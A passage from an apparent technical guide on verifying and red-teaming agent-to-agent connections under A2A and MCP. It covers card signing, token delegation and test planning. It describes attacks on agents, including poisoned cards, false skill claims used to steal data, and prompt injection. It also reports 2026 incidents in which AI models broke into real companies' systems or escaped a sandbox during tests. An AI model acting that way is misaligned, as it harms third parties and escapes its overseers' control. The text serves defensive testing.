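A list of recipients from vendor B is useful to company A only to the extent that A can check it. When A delegates a task to B's research agent, A relies on four claims, and evidence for one doesn't support the others.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| B published this card | A signature that A checks with a key it knows to be B's | Whether the card is true and up to date |
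| The party on the connection is who it claims to be | A TLS certificate for the server, a token or certificate for the caller | Whether an attacker controls that party's agent |
| B's agent can do what the card advertises | Trial tasks, or a statement signed by an independent tester | Whether it will work the same way next month |
| B's agent did what B reports | Signed receipts, hardware attestation, checks of the artifact | Anything that B left out |

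### How a vendor signs its card

Signatures are optional in A2A. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* builds them from two existing internet standards. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme fixes how a card's data turns into bytes, and JSON Web Signature (JWS) fixes how software signs those bytes. B needs a key pair, which consists of a private key that only B holds and a public key that anyone may have. Signing works like this:

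1. B's software takes the card without its `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself. It also drops fields that nobody set.
2. It puts the rest into canonical form by sorting the field names, removing unnecessary spaces, and writing numbers and text in one fixed way.
3. It creates a header with the signing algorithm (`alg`), the key's identifier (`kid`) and, optionally, a web address that supplies the public key (`jku`).
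4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop, and signs the result with the private key.
5. It adds the header and the signature to the card, which remains readable.

The text that B signs is therefore

BASE64URL(header) ‖ "." ‖ BASE64URL(canonical card)

where BASE64URL is an encoding that uses only characters that are safe in web addresses. To verify the card, A's software finds the public key, rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received, and checks the signature against the result. According to the documentation for *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a software package that connects agents over A2A, Rust and Python would produce different bytes from the same card without a canonical form.

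Suppose B signs the card shown at the start. Without its tags and sample requests, the debt skill looks like this in canonical form:

```json
{"description":"Reports the debt of named companies.","id":"debt-report","name":"Debt report"}
```

An attacker who can edit a catalogue's copy of the card then adds one word:

```json
{"description":"Reports the audited debt of named companies.","id":"debt-report","name":"Debt report"}
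```

A's software rebuilds the signed text, gets different bytes and rejects the card. If B itself had added "audited" to the skill before signing, the same wording would match the signature and A's software would accept the card, even though nobody audits B's figures.

A genuine card can also fail the check. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* keeps required fields in the canonical form even when they are empty, but its step-by-step instructions for signing and verifying call for removing default values without repeating that exception. If A's developers followed only those steps, their software would drop an empty `description` that B had signed, and the signature would no longer match. The same happens if B explicitly set `streaming` to `false` and A's parser treats that as a missing field. A tester should include a card with both fields set this way and confirm that it passes.

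### Whose key is it?

A signature identifies B only if A knows that the public key belongs to B. The `jku` address can't establish this, because whoever signs the card also chooses the address. An attacker who has altered B's card can create a new key pair, sign the card again, and point `jku` to a server that holds the new public key. A's software could follow every verification step and still accept the card.

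Lotfi and colleagues list this gap among their eleven findings. The specification lets a client use either the `jku` address or its own store of trusted keys, and no rule ties the key's address to the vendor's domain. In the specification's sample card, the agent runs at `georoute-agent.example.com`, the provider's website is `www.examplegeoservices.com`, and the key is at `example.com`. These are placeholders, but a client that received a real card like this would have no rule for deciding whether the key belonged to the provider.

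A could require the key to come from B's own domain. This would stop an attacker who publishes the altered card elsewhere, but not one who has broken into B's web server. A server using *jacs 0.6.1*, a package for signing documents, publishes both the signed card and the public keys, so an intruder could replace both. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider a hijacked honest vendor more dangerous than a fraudulent new one, partly because customers have already vetted the honest vendor.

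A can fix this by obtaining B's public key through another channel, for example when the companies sign their contract. A stores the key as a trust anchor, a key that its administrators have chosen to trust for a particular purpose, and its software ignores `jku`. *Card signing*, a guide for the AG2 agent framework, shows that this takes little code. The verifier passes `kid` and `jku` to a function that the developer supplies. In the guide's sample, the function ignores both and returns a key that the program already has. If the function instead downloaded whatever `jku` pointed to, the problem would return.

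Trust anchors create extra work whenever B changes its key, because B's customers must store the new one. A card can carry several signatures, so B can sign with both the old and new keys until they have done so.

Companies without a contract could use DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, as the other channel. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, a vendor publishes a public key in DNS and its server proves that it holds the matching private key. An intruder on B's web server would then have to change B's DNS records too, or steal the private key. Agent Community cautions that the proof doesn't authenticate a user, authorise an action or describe what an agent can do.

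### Tests for a signed card

To test A's verification, the tester stands in for B and serves several versions of one card. The first row below is the control, because software that rejected every card would pass all the other tests.

| Card that A receives | Correct result |
|---|---|
| B's signed card, with its fields reordered and extra spaces | Accept |
| The same card with one word altered after signing | Reject |
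| A card signed with an unknown key, with `jku` pointing to the tester's server | Reject, preferably without contacting the server |
| A card that names B as provider but has vendor C's signature | Reject, even if A trusts C's key for C's own card |
| A card signed with an expired or revoked key | Reject |
| An old card of B's with a valid signature | Reject if A has already accepted a newer one |
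| B's card without any signature | Reject if A knows that B signs its cards |

The test with the unknown key can also expose server-side request forgery. If A's software fetches the key before it decides whether to trust the address in `jku`, an attacker can set `jku` to an address inside A's private network.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but the signature's header has no field for an expiry date, and the section on signing doesn't explain how a client learns that B has revoked a key. A therefore has to keep expiry and revocation dates in its own key store, and the tester should change a date there to find out whether the software checks it.

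Replaying an old card works because the header has no required issue time either. Suppose last year's card lists an address that B has given up and somebody else now controls. B's signature on that card is still valid. A's software can remember the newest version it has accepted and refuse older ones, but A2A doesn't define how to order version numbers, and B may have a good reason to return to an earlier card. Revoking the old key would invalidate every card signed only with that key, including any B still wanted to use.

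An attacker who can't forge a card's signature may delete it instead. An unsigned card is valid under A2A, and the specification only recommends that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, so A needs its own record of which vendors sign. Ghumare notes that the Python kit raises one error for a missing signature and another for an invalid one. The tester should check that A's application stops in both cases, since a developer may be ignoring the missing-signature error so that unsigned agents work.

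Two mistakes can make a mathematically valid signature worthless. A verifier that lets the card choose any algorithm may misuse a key in a way that lets an attacker forge a signature, so AG2 advises accepting only the algorithms in use. The vendor may also have signed with a sample key whose private half is published in an internet standard. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a commercial checker, describes a test for such keys.

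If B offers an extended card, which a client can fetch only after logging in, the tester should repeat all these tests on it, because it may list skills that the public card doesn't.

### How many public cards have signatures?

The published counts don't show how common signed agent cards are. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many of their 310 cards had signatures, and neither does Lane (2026) in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*. Lane looked for cards on 22,341 hosts listed in a catalogue of web services. Of these, 20,185 responded, and 65 providers published a card. Some of the cards lead to MCP servers, so the number of cards isn't a count of working A2A agents.

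The only estimate comes from Pico's post *Every A2A agent card now has a free trust report page*, which reports that "almost none" of 50 agent cards in one registry had signed capabilities or provenance that others could verify. This is weak evidence because Pico gives no exact number and runs the trust audit that the post promotes.

Lane argues that a card is nearly impossible to fake because it has to come from the provider's own host. Finding an unsigned card on that host is reasonable evidence of who published it, as long as nobody else controls the host. It doesn't help when an intruder has replaced the card, or when A reads a copy from a catalogue.

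### Who is on the connection now?

B's signed card is public, so anyone can copy it and serve it from another address. A can detect this by contacting the address in the signed card and checking that the server's TLS certificate matches that address. B, in turn, must find out who is calling.

Many callers use OAuth, a standard in which a login server issues a token that other services accept. The token may contain the caller's identity, its permissions and an expiry time, all signed by the login server. An ordinary token works for anyone who has it. With mutual TLS, the caller also presents a certificate and proves during the connection that it holds the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. But if B's gateway handles the encryption, B's agent receives only what the gateway passes on. A tester should bypass the gateway and send the agent a request with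 an invented identity in the gateway's format, which the agent should reject.

Lotfi and colleagues recommend three additions to tokens as a remedy for lost identity in delegation chains. An audience restriction names the service that may accept the token, so B can't use a token from A at C. Sender binding ties the token to a private key. The caller proves that it holds this key through mutual TLS or through DPoP, a method in which it signs a short statement for each request. Token exchange lets B trade the token it received for a new one that it can use at C. The new token could contain this:

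```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company-a.example",
  "sub": "E-17",
  "aud": "https://agents.vendor-c.example",
  "scope": "accounts.read",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "vendor-b-research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "company-a-assistant" }
  },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint of B's public key" }
}
```

A's login server (`iss`) issued this token for employee E-17 (`sub`), and only C may accept it (`aud`). It allows C to release accounts until 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026, which `exp` gives in seconds since 1970. The outer `act` names B's agent as the party now acting for the employee, and the inner `act` names A's assistant, which acted before it. The fingerprint in `cnf` makes the token useless to anyone without B's private key.

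C can now apply the employee's permissions as well as B's. To get the token, B had to tell A's login server that it wanted to contact C, so A learns about C before any data leaves B. B may object to this for the commercial reasons discussed earlier. C also has to trust A's login server, which requires an agreement between two companies that may never have dealt with each other.

The token doesn't prove that the employee wanted a particular request. An attacker who controls B's agent and its key can use the token for anything in its scope until it expires. Short lifetimes and narrow scopes limit the damage. A tester can check both by requesting a token from the login server that exceeds the original's limits, such as one with permission to change accounts or a later expiry time. The server should either refuse the request or issue a token with the original limits.

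The technology for this already exists. The standards for token exchange and for naming a token's audience date from 2020, and DPoP dates from 2023. A2A doesn't require any of them, but it recommends binding a credential to the agent that requested it if the credential has to pass through a chain of agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, has also received proposals for callers that have no contract with the service. Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) write in *Registry and Signature Agent card* that programs now identify themselves inconsistently, some with a name in the request and others through published lists of internet addresses. Their draft describes a registry and a card for operators that sign their web requests. These would help C identify the operator that sent a request, but not the employee it was for. The document is an individual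 draft without official approval and expires on 28 December 2026 unless it is renewed.

### Can the agent do what its card advertises?

The vendor supplies everything in a card's list of skills. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that follows every rule of A2A while advertising skills it doesn't have. It uses these false claims to win a task, copies the confidential data in the request and returns an invented report. No step causes a protocol error, and signing the card doesn't prevent the attack.

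They propose that an independent organisation sign a statement about each skill. The statement would name the skill, the agent, the agent's signing key and a validity period. Before A delegated a sensitive task, its software would have to verify the statement using a key from its own trust anchors, not a key supplied by the card. A2A could add this through an extension. It remains a proposal, and someone would still have to decide what an attester must test, who pays for the tests and who is liable if the statement is wrong.

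Testing each skill separately could also miss the danger of combining them. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe cards whose skills look harmless alone but not together. For example, an attester might approve one skill that reads supplier contracts and another that emails reports without considering that a single task could use both.

A doesn't have to wait for attesters, because it can give B's agent trial tasks whose answers it already knows. For the debt skill, A could ask about companies whose published accounts its own staff have checked. The set should include some awkward cases:

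- two companies with similar names, to see whether the agent asks which one A means
- a company that has restated its accounts, to see whether the agent uses the new figures
- a company that doesn't exist, for which the right answer is that there is no data

A should decide in advance which answers count as correct and send the trial tasks from an ordinary customer account, mixed with real work. If B can recognise a trial, it can give the task to a better model or a human analyst. Published test questions have a similar weakness, since B could prepare for them.

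Trial tasks will probably catch an agent that invents its reports but miss one that does good work and also copies the data. They also can't show whether B's agent found the answer itself or bought it from another vendor. The difference may not affect accuracy, but it matters if A has forbidden B to share A's data.

### When the agent changes after approval

A approves the agent as it was when examined, but B can change it the next day. Changes to the card are easy to detect, because A can compare the new card with the copy it approved. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, advises vendors to treat changes to skill identifiers, addresses and capabilities as breaking changes and to raise the card's version number. That list omits the descriptions, which A's model reads and which can hide an instruction, so A should compare the whole card rather than rely on the version number.

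A signature won't reveal this kind of change either, since B can sign the new card with the same key. A's software could hold a card for review if B changes an address, an authentication method, a skill or any text that reaches a model, but accept a new icon without review. The tester changes each of these in turn and checks which cards A's assistant starts using without approval.

Changes that leave the card the same are much harder to detect. For example, B can replace its model, rewrite its instructions or start using a new data supplier. An independent statement about a skill might also remain formally valid, because B's identity and signing key haven't changed. A can require B by contract to announce such changes, and can repeat its own trial tasks at irregular intervals. Worse results would suggest that something has changed, but a language model's answers also vary when nothing has,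 so A should run the tasks several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal.

*A2A Trust* (Trujillo, 2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, covers full re-verification, explicit grants between organisations and revocation by one side alone. Revocation matters most when A discovers a change, because A can withdraw access without waiting for B to agree that there is a problem. To test this, A withdraws B's access during a task and checks whether any of B's tokens still work.

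### Can B prove what its agent did?

B could sign a receipt for each task. It might contain hashes of A's request and of the artifact, the task's identifier, the time and a list of the organisations that received data. A can then show that B delivered this artifact in answer to this request, even if B later denies it. The receipt doesn't show that the artifact is correct or that the list is complete. As with B's logs, A can check the list only against somebody else's record, such as a receipt signed by C.

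The *jacs 0.6.1* package does part of this by wrapping an artifact in a signed record that it can verify later. Its A2A extension is optional, so a client can use B's agent and ignore the signatures. The package's existence isn't evidence that companies use it with one another.

Hardware attestation provides evidence about the program itself. Some processors can run software in a protected area and sign a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded there. A sends a random number, the processor signs it together with the measurement, and A compares the measurement with the expected value. The random number prevents B from replaying an old answer. If everything matches, the check shows that the expected program is running in the protected area of a genuine processor.

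Cloud providers already rent out machines with this feature, but A2A's core card has no field for the evidence, so A and B would need an extension or a private agreement. A also has to know which measurement to expect. B won't want to publish its software, but an auditor could examine it and give A the hash of the approved version. The verified program can still follow a malicious instruction from a web page, because the measurement doesn't include the text an agent reads while working. If B's agent sends its prompts to a model at another company, the measurement doesn't cover that model either.

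Checking the artifact requires the least cooperation from B. Ordinary software at A can add up the figures in B's table and check the totals. A can also require a source for every figure. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives an example of an extension in which an artifact lists its source's title, address and access date, along with the relevant passage. A's staff or software can open the source and look for the number. They should choose some of the sources themselves, because B could cite a page it wrote itself.

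Checking only a few figures may miss an error. Suppose B's table contains 60 figures, three of which are false, and A checks ten at random. The chance that A misses all three is

50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 ≈ 57%

If A checks 30 figures, the chance falls to about 12%. A should therefore check every figure that could change an important decision and sample the rest.

Repeating a request is less useful than with ordinary software. B's agent may word its report differently or find newer data, so a different answer doesn't prove a fault, and matching answers may both contain the same mistake. If A needs to repeat a calculation exactly, it should ask B for the input data and the formula and run the calculation itself. A correct result doesn't show which other systems received A's question while B's agent was working on it.

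## How should a live test be run, and what do its numbers show?

Most of these tests try to make an agent do something its owner wouldn't want. If company A's tester runs them against vendor B's live agent, that agent might spend B's money, read another customer's data or pass the attack on to vendor C. The companies therefore have to agree beforehand what the tester may touch, and set up the test so that a mistake can't affect anything else.

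### A plan for A, B and C

The figures below are examples for a test lasting a few days.

| Part of the plan | What the companies agree |
|---|---|
| Permission | Each company signs for its own systems and names the tester, the dates, the test accounts and the kinds of attack |
| Endpoints | One test address per company, plus the tester's listener. Everything else is out of scope, even if an agent can reach it |
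| Data | Invented employees, suppliers and contracts, with a different marker in each place that should stay private |
| Spending | At most 2,000 tasks, 20 at a time, and $1,000 in model fees |
| Actions | No real payments, orders or emails. Replacement tools record what the agent tried to do |
| Stopping | One person at each company who can cut off its agent within a minute while the test is running |
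| Clean-up | Revoke the test tokens, delete the webhooks and erase the test conversations |

Ordinary software has to enforce these limits. Telling the agent to respect them isn't enough, because the test checks whether the agent follows its instructions under attack.

If A shuts down its assistant, B's and C's agents may keep working. A can ask B to cancel, but the state `CANCELED` is only B's report and doesn't show that C has stopped. Each company therefore needs its own switch that revokes the test tokens and blocks its agent's outgoing traffic. Straiker, a security vendor, recommends keeping the shutdown controls outside the environment where the agent runs, so that a fault there can't disable them. Before the first attack, the tester should try the switches by starting a long, harmless task, stopping it, and checking whether C receives any more requests.

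The first round uses a staging copy, a separate installation with the same model, instructions and permissions as the real agent but with invented data and replacement tools. The tester can run attacks there that might do damage, such as floods of unfinished tasks, circular delegation and requests for internal addresses.

A staging copy may still differ from the production system, for example in its login settings. A short round in production can check for such differences, using only tests that are harmless if they succeed. The two-customer test is suitable because the tester owns both accounts. A poisoned card is also suitable if its instruction asks only for a made-up word. The tester should send these requests slowly, while B's staff are watching. Each test should also start a new conversation, since B's agent might otherwise use the planted text when it answers a real employee.

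### What B's permission doesn't cover

B can permit attacks on its own systems but not on C's. In many countries, accessing a computer without its owner's permission is a crime, and being C's customer doesn't give B that permission. The same applies to the credit register behind C, the company that hosts B's servers and the provider of B's model, each of which may have its own rules on security testing.

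A tester who sends every request to B can easily overlook the risk to C, an outside service that B's agent calls. If B's agent forwards a hostile message, it becomes an attack on C, sent with B's token. The tester may not know that C exists, so the permission form should ask B to list every outside service that its agent can call, including MCP tools.

For each service on the list, the companies can get the owner's permission, replace the service with a stand-in, or block it. B then has to enforce the list on its outgoing traffic. Straiker argues that an approved destination must stay the same after a redirect or a delegation, so that a reachable service can't become an unnoticed relay to others. If C's test agent can call a fourth company, C needs a list too.

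### Tests that reached real companies

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during security tests. All three developers were using test environments from Irregular, a company that assesses AI models before release. The tests involved single models, not agents from different vendors, but they show that a test can unintentionally exceed its scope.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Each model was supposed to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding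 with Irregular. In four of the six runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website, which the model then attacked.

Meta confirmed a similar case in August. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* quotes Meta blaming a configuration error by Irregular, and Irregular calling it the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta also told Fortune (2026) about the incident and promised a full retrospective, but none seems to have appeared by early October.

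Google disclosed a similar incident in September. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). In a statement reported in *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), Google said the model had mistaken the three websites for part of the authorised test.

The accounts differ on what the models were told. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that the instructions in the scenario with the shared name included the target's internal addresses. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported that none of its prompts specified which systems were in scope. Both could be true, because a prompt can give the target's addresses without saying that everything else is off limits. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the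 company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, partly because the test network could reach it.

Sabin also cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. A, B and C could easily make the same mistake if each assumed that another company had blocked internet access.

The incidents went unnoticed for months. Google's happened in May, and Irregular says it notified the developers in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic's July search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. A brief trial of the environment would probably not have revealed the problem, since Anthropic says these runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular found that models usually strayed late in a run.

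For A, B and C, this means blocking all outgoing traffic by default and opening only the agreed addresses. The tester should try to reach a blocked address from each machine before the test and regularly during it. Someone should also watch the connections live. Anthropic lists this among the measures that could have exposed its problem sooner.

If a tester invents a supplier that shares a name with a real company, B's agent may contact the real one. This is a particular risk with a research agent, whose job is to look companies up. Internet standards reserve addresses ending in `.example`, so nobody can register one for a real business. Irregular recommends rechecking names before every run because people constantly register new domains.

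### Why the agent can't be the safeguard

Google says Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. One of Anthropic's models also stopped, which Anthropic treated as a hopeful sign in July. When its researchers later restarted that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may just have been luck.

A monitor that relies on the agent's explanations can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and these would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most serious, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. An automatic stop should therefore depend on the agent's actions, such as opening a connection to an unlisted address.

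The companies disagree about how far the models were at fault. Google doesn't regard its case as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic at first described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure, but in September it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence and acted recklessly. Irregular describes all the disclosures as one underlying issue. A critic named Woodward objected in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a shared root cause doesn't make separate break-ins a single incident. His objection is reasonable, since several organisations were breached. After its longer investigation, Anthropic still holds that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented its incidents, and that finding is more useful to someone planning a test than these disagreements are.

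Isolating a test doesn't remove all the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access for a test and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, though no model escaped its sandbox, according to ComplexDiscovery. In July, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A's finance assistant is much less likely to do either, because nobody has asked it to attack anything and its model normally runs with safeguards that were switched off in these tests. But a tester who feeds it hostile instructions is trying to make it misbehave, and should keep real credentials and customer data out of its reach.

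### What to count

Once the test is safe to run, the tester has to deal with agents that respond differently each time. Existing guidance offers little help with this. Nguyen and colleagues scored how well 16 security frameworks cover nine groups of risks, using a three-point scale on which they expected an average of at least 2. Risks from agents' unpredictable behaviour had the lowest average, 1.231.

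A tester needs at least these measures:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked sessions in which the attacker achieves a goal that the tester defined in advance.
- **Task success under attack** is the share of attacked sessions in which the assistant completes the employee's task correctly and the attacker fails.
- **The false alarm rate** is the share of honest sessions that a defence wrongly blocks or flags.

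A session here is one complete attempt, starting from a new conversation. Suppose the tester runs 300 attacked and 300 honest sessions without a filter on B's messages, then repeats all 600 with the filter.

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 60 of 300 (20%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Task success under attack | 225 of 300 (75%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| False alarm rate | No filter to raise alarms | 45 of 300 (15%) |

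The filter stops most of the attacks, but it also blocks about one honest session in seven. A report that gave only the first row would leave out these blocked sessions. An assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless.

A task should count as successful only if the attacker also fails, because an attack can succeed without changing the employee's answer, as in Unit 42's demonstrations. As in the tests of whole chains, the tester should also report the success rate for only the sessions in which the hostile text reached the model.

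Small tests have a wide margin of error. Three successes in 30 sessions and 30 in 300 both give a rate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) is about 2% to 27% for the small test and about 7% to 14% for the large one.

### What does a clean result rule out?

Suppose the attack never succeeds. If its true chance of success in each session is *p*, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

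*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is about 9.5% for 30 sessions and about 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives a quick approximation.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker may have many attempts. Over 300 sessions, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A clean test of any size cannot rule out a success rate that would give an attacker with the same number of attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5% over 300 attempts, the success rate per session would have to be about 0.017% or less. Demonstrating such a low rate would take about 17,500 clean sessions.

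Few companies will run that many. A can instead limit how often an outside agent may try, and make sure one success does little harm. If the assistant can read only three suppliers' names while it talks to B, an attack that works once in 300 sessions exposes three names.

### When sessions aren't independent

These calculations assume that every session has the same chance of failure and that no session affects another. Shared memory breaks the second assumption, because text planted in one session can influence the next. Reusing the same attack also weakens the result. Suppose the tester writes 30 hostile messages and sends each one ten times. If the wording entirely determines what the model does, the 300 sessions contain only 30 independent results, and the upper bound after a test with no failures is 9.5% rather than 1%.

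Anthropic's six runs in the 2026 incidents were among 141,006, a rate of about one in 23,500, and Irregular similarly gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. But four of the six runs used the same scenario and hit the same company. The overall rate combines that scenario with many others that didn't have its fault, so it is a poor estimate of the chance of a break-in the next time somebody runs that scenario.

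An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by learning from each of the assistant's refusals and changing the next request, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. A fixed set of attacks can't measure this. The tester should also give a person or an attacking model a set number of attempts, let the attacker change approach after each failure, and report how often the attacker succeeds within that limit.

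Repeating a request helps an attacker, even one who doesn't adapt. Qiao and colleagues obtained their secret key in three of five runs by asking up to 15 times, after five single requests had failed. A constant chance of about 6% per request could explain both results, since 1 − 0.94¹⁵ is about 60%, so the experiment doesn't show that repetition made the model more likely to reveal the key. The five initial failures proved little, because the upper bound on the success rate after five clean runs is 45%.

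### What the benchmarks measured

The published 2025 and 2026 tests of attacks between agents measure such different things that their percentages can't be ranked against each other or compared with A's result.

| Test | Design | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupinacci and colleagues, 2025 | One agent tells another to install malware | 18 models current in July 2025 | All 18 obeyed at least once |
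| *MAGPIE*, 2025 | Agents with private information talk in a group | Four, including GPT-4o | 50% to 60% leaked it when other agents asked |
| Qiao and colleagues, 2026 | An agent that holds a secret key receives requests for it | Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters | 0 of 5 with one request, 3 of 5 with up to 15 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | A client asks a remote agent to fetch data from an internal address | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The data came back in all 300 test cases |

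The first result counts a model as vulnerable if it obeyed even once in up to 18 attempts, so it isn't an attack success rate. Over 18 attempts, a model that obeyed only 15% of the time would have had about a 95% chance of being counted as vulnerable. Li and colleagues' result is a rate, but it measures how often an agent fetches an address on request, which is much closer to the agent's normal work than installing malware is.

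The table also can't show whether agents became safer between 2025 and 2026, because the tests differ in design and the two from 2026 used models that were already old. A tester could better measure change over time with *ConVerse*, from 2025, by running its 864 attacks on successive models.

None of these tests used a live connection between different vendors' products. Li and colleagues come closest, since they used the A2A project's official samples, but they ran the whole system themselves on one model. Unit 42 and Keysight also set up both sides of their demonstrations. The published rates therefore leave out much of what could matter between A and B, such as their login rules, their filters and the instructions each company wrote without seeing the other's. The most relevant figure for A will be the one it measures on its own connection.

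### When B changes its model

That figure goes out of date whenever B changes its model, even if the Agent Card stays the same. A's own assistant can also change without notice if A rents a model under a name that always points to the newest version.

Results can differ widely between models. Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation and ran several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. The next update may not improve results, though, and an improvement against one attack may not extend to others. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A's staging test has the same weakness if B's agent can tell invented suppliers from real ones.

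The tester should therefore record with every result the date, the model versions as far as the vendors disclose them, a hash of B's card, and a copy of the instructions and permissions that A's assistant had. An update during a test can also distort a comparison. If the tester runs all the honest sessions on Monday and all the attacks on Thursday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of the attack. Running the two kinds of session in random order avoids this.

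A should repeat the full test when either company announces a new model or new instructions, when an agent gains a tool or a wider permission, and when another vendor joins the chain. After a fix, the tester should rerun the original attack along with reworded versions, because the fix may work only against the original wording.

A can run a small set of saved attacks every week to catch unannounced changes. Suppose the usual success rate is 1% and an update raises it to 10%. A weekly set of 30 sessions would then have about a 96% chance of producing at least one success. It would also have about a 26% chance in a week when nothing had changed, so a single success is a reason to run the full test before suspending B. If the rate rose only from 1% to 2%, about 45% of weeks would produce a success, and A would need months of results to distinguish the increase from chance.

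## Who should fix what a test finds?

When a test exposes a weakness in the interface between two companies' agents, several parties could fix it. The protocol's designers can add a rule, and the developers of a software kit can change its defaults. The companies that run the agents can tighten permissions, and model developers can train their models to resist hostile text.

Changing the protocol makes the most sense when several companies must do the same thing. For example, B can't tell C which employee is asking unless C's software is built to read her name from where B puts it. A check that most servers need is better put in a development kit, because many developers keep the kit's defaults. The deploying company knows things nobody else does, such as which contracts are confidential, and it can change a setting the same day. No rule in A2A or MCP could have settled which bots were allowed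 to trigger which others in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit.

A model that resists prompt injection better would be safer on every interface it uses. But no developer can promise that its model will ignore every hostile instruction, so A still has to limit the damage when the model follows one.

### Commands that run before anyone checks them

In April 2026, these arguments were on opposite sides of a dispute over MCP. With MCP's local transport, STDIO, an AI application runs a command to start a tool as a program on the same machine, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes products in which an outsider could supply that command.

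OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, a research tool that let users add their own MCP server by entering the command to start it. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers entered an ordinary operating-system command instead. No MCP server started and the tool returned an error, but the command had already run. They traced the behaviour to an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and then to Anthropic's original MCP code.

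Vendor B would have the same flaw if it let customers connect their own tools to its research agent and passed their text straight to this function. Company D could then run commands on B's server and perhaps read A's research without sending any A2A messages.

OX reports running commands on six live platforms. It also got a harmless test entry into nine of the eleven MCP registries it tried. Its advisory lists ten vulnerable products, three of which had patches. Two of the ten share an identifier, which may be a misprint. OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is less certain. OX counts about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and its figure of 150 million downloads doesn't show how many installations let an outsider choose the command.

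OX Security calls the flaw architectural because Anthropic's official kits in every supported language run the command they receive, so every developer who uses them inherits the risk. It wanted the kits to accept only commands that use approved programs, or only commands declared in advance in a manifest. OX expected either change to protect every product instantly, but developers would first have to install the new version. Restricting commands to approved programs may also be too weak. Upsonic, one of the products OX lists, already did this, but attackers could get around the restriction through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`, which can download and run other code.

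Anthropic and LangChain told OX that this was expected behaviour. Anthropic didn't consider it a valid vulnerability because it required "explicit user permission for the file change", ITPro reports. The best argument for this position is that STDIO exists to start programs, and a kit can't distinguish the programs its user wants from other programs. The security company ARMO compared it to installing a software package, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, which rejects the comparison as beside the point. MCP's maintainers had written "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution" in their meeting notes of 31 March, which the security company Cantina quotes.

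Anthropic's reply fits a developer who installs a tool on her own laptop and approves the command, but not GPT Researcher, where someone using a web page could run commands on another person's server without the owner's approval. The application is at fault because it treated a stranger's text as a command. But when so many teams make the same mistake with a function, its designers should make it harder to misuse. Application developers have to keep untrusted text away from the command, and the kits could help by requiring a deliberate extra step before they run a command that nobody declared in advance.

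Anthropic left the design unchanged but updated its security guidance to advise caution with STDIO, and OX worked with individual projects on patches. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Policy* states that the STDIO transport is not a sandbox and that companies running STDIO servers with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. According to Cantina, MCP also requires applications that install local servers in one click to show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval.

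OX addressed its demand to Anthropic, but Anthropic had already donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware notes. A change to the protocol now has to go through the project's proposal process.

### Is A2A at fault?

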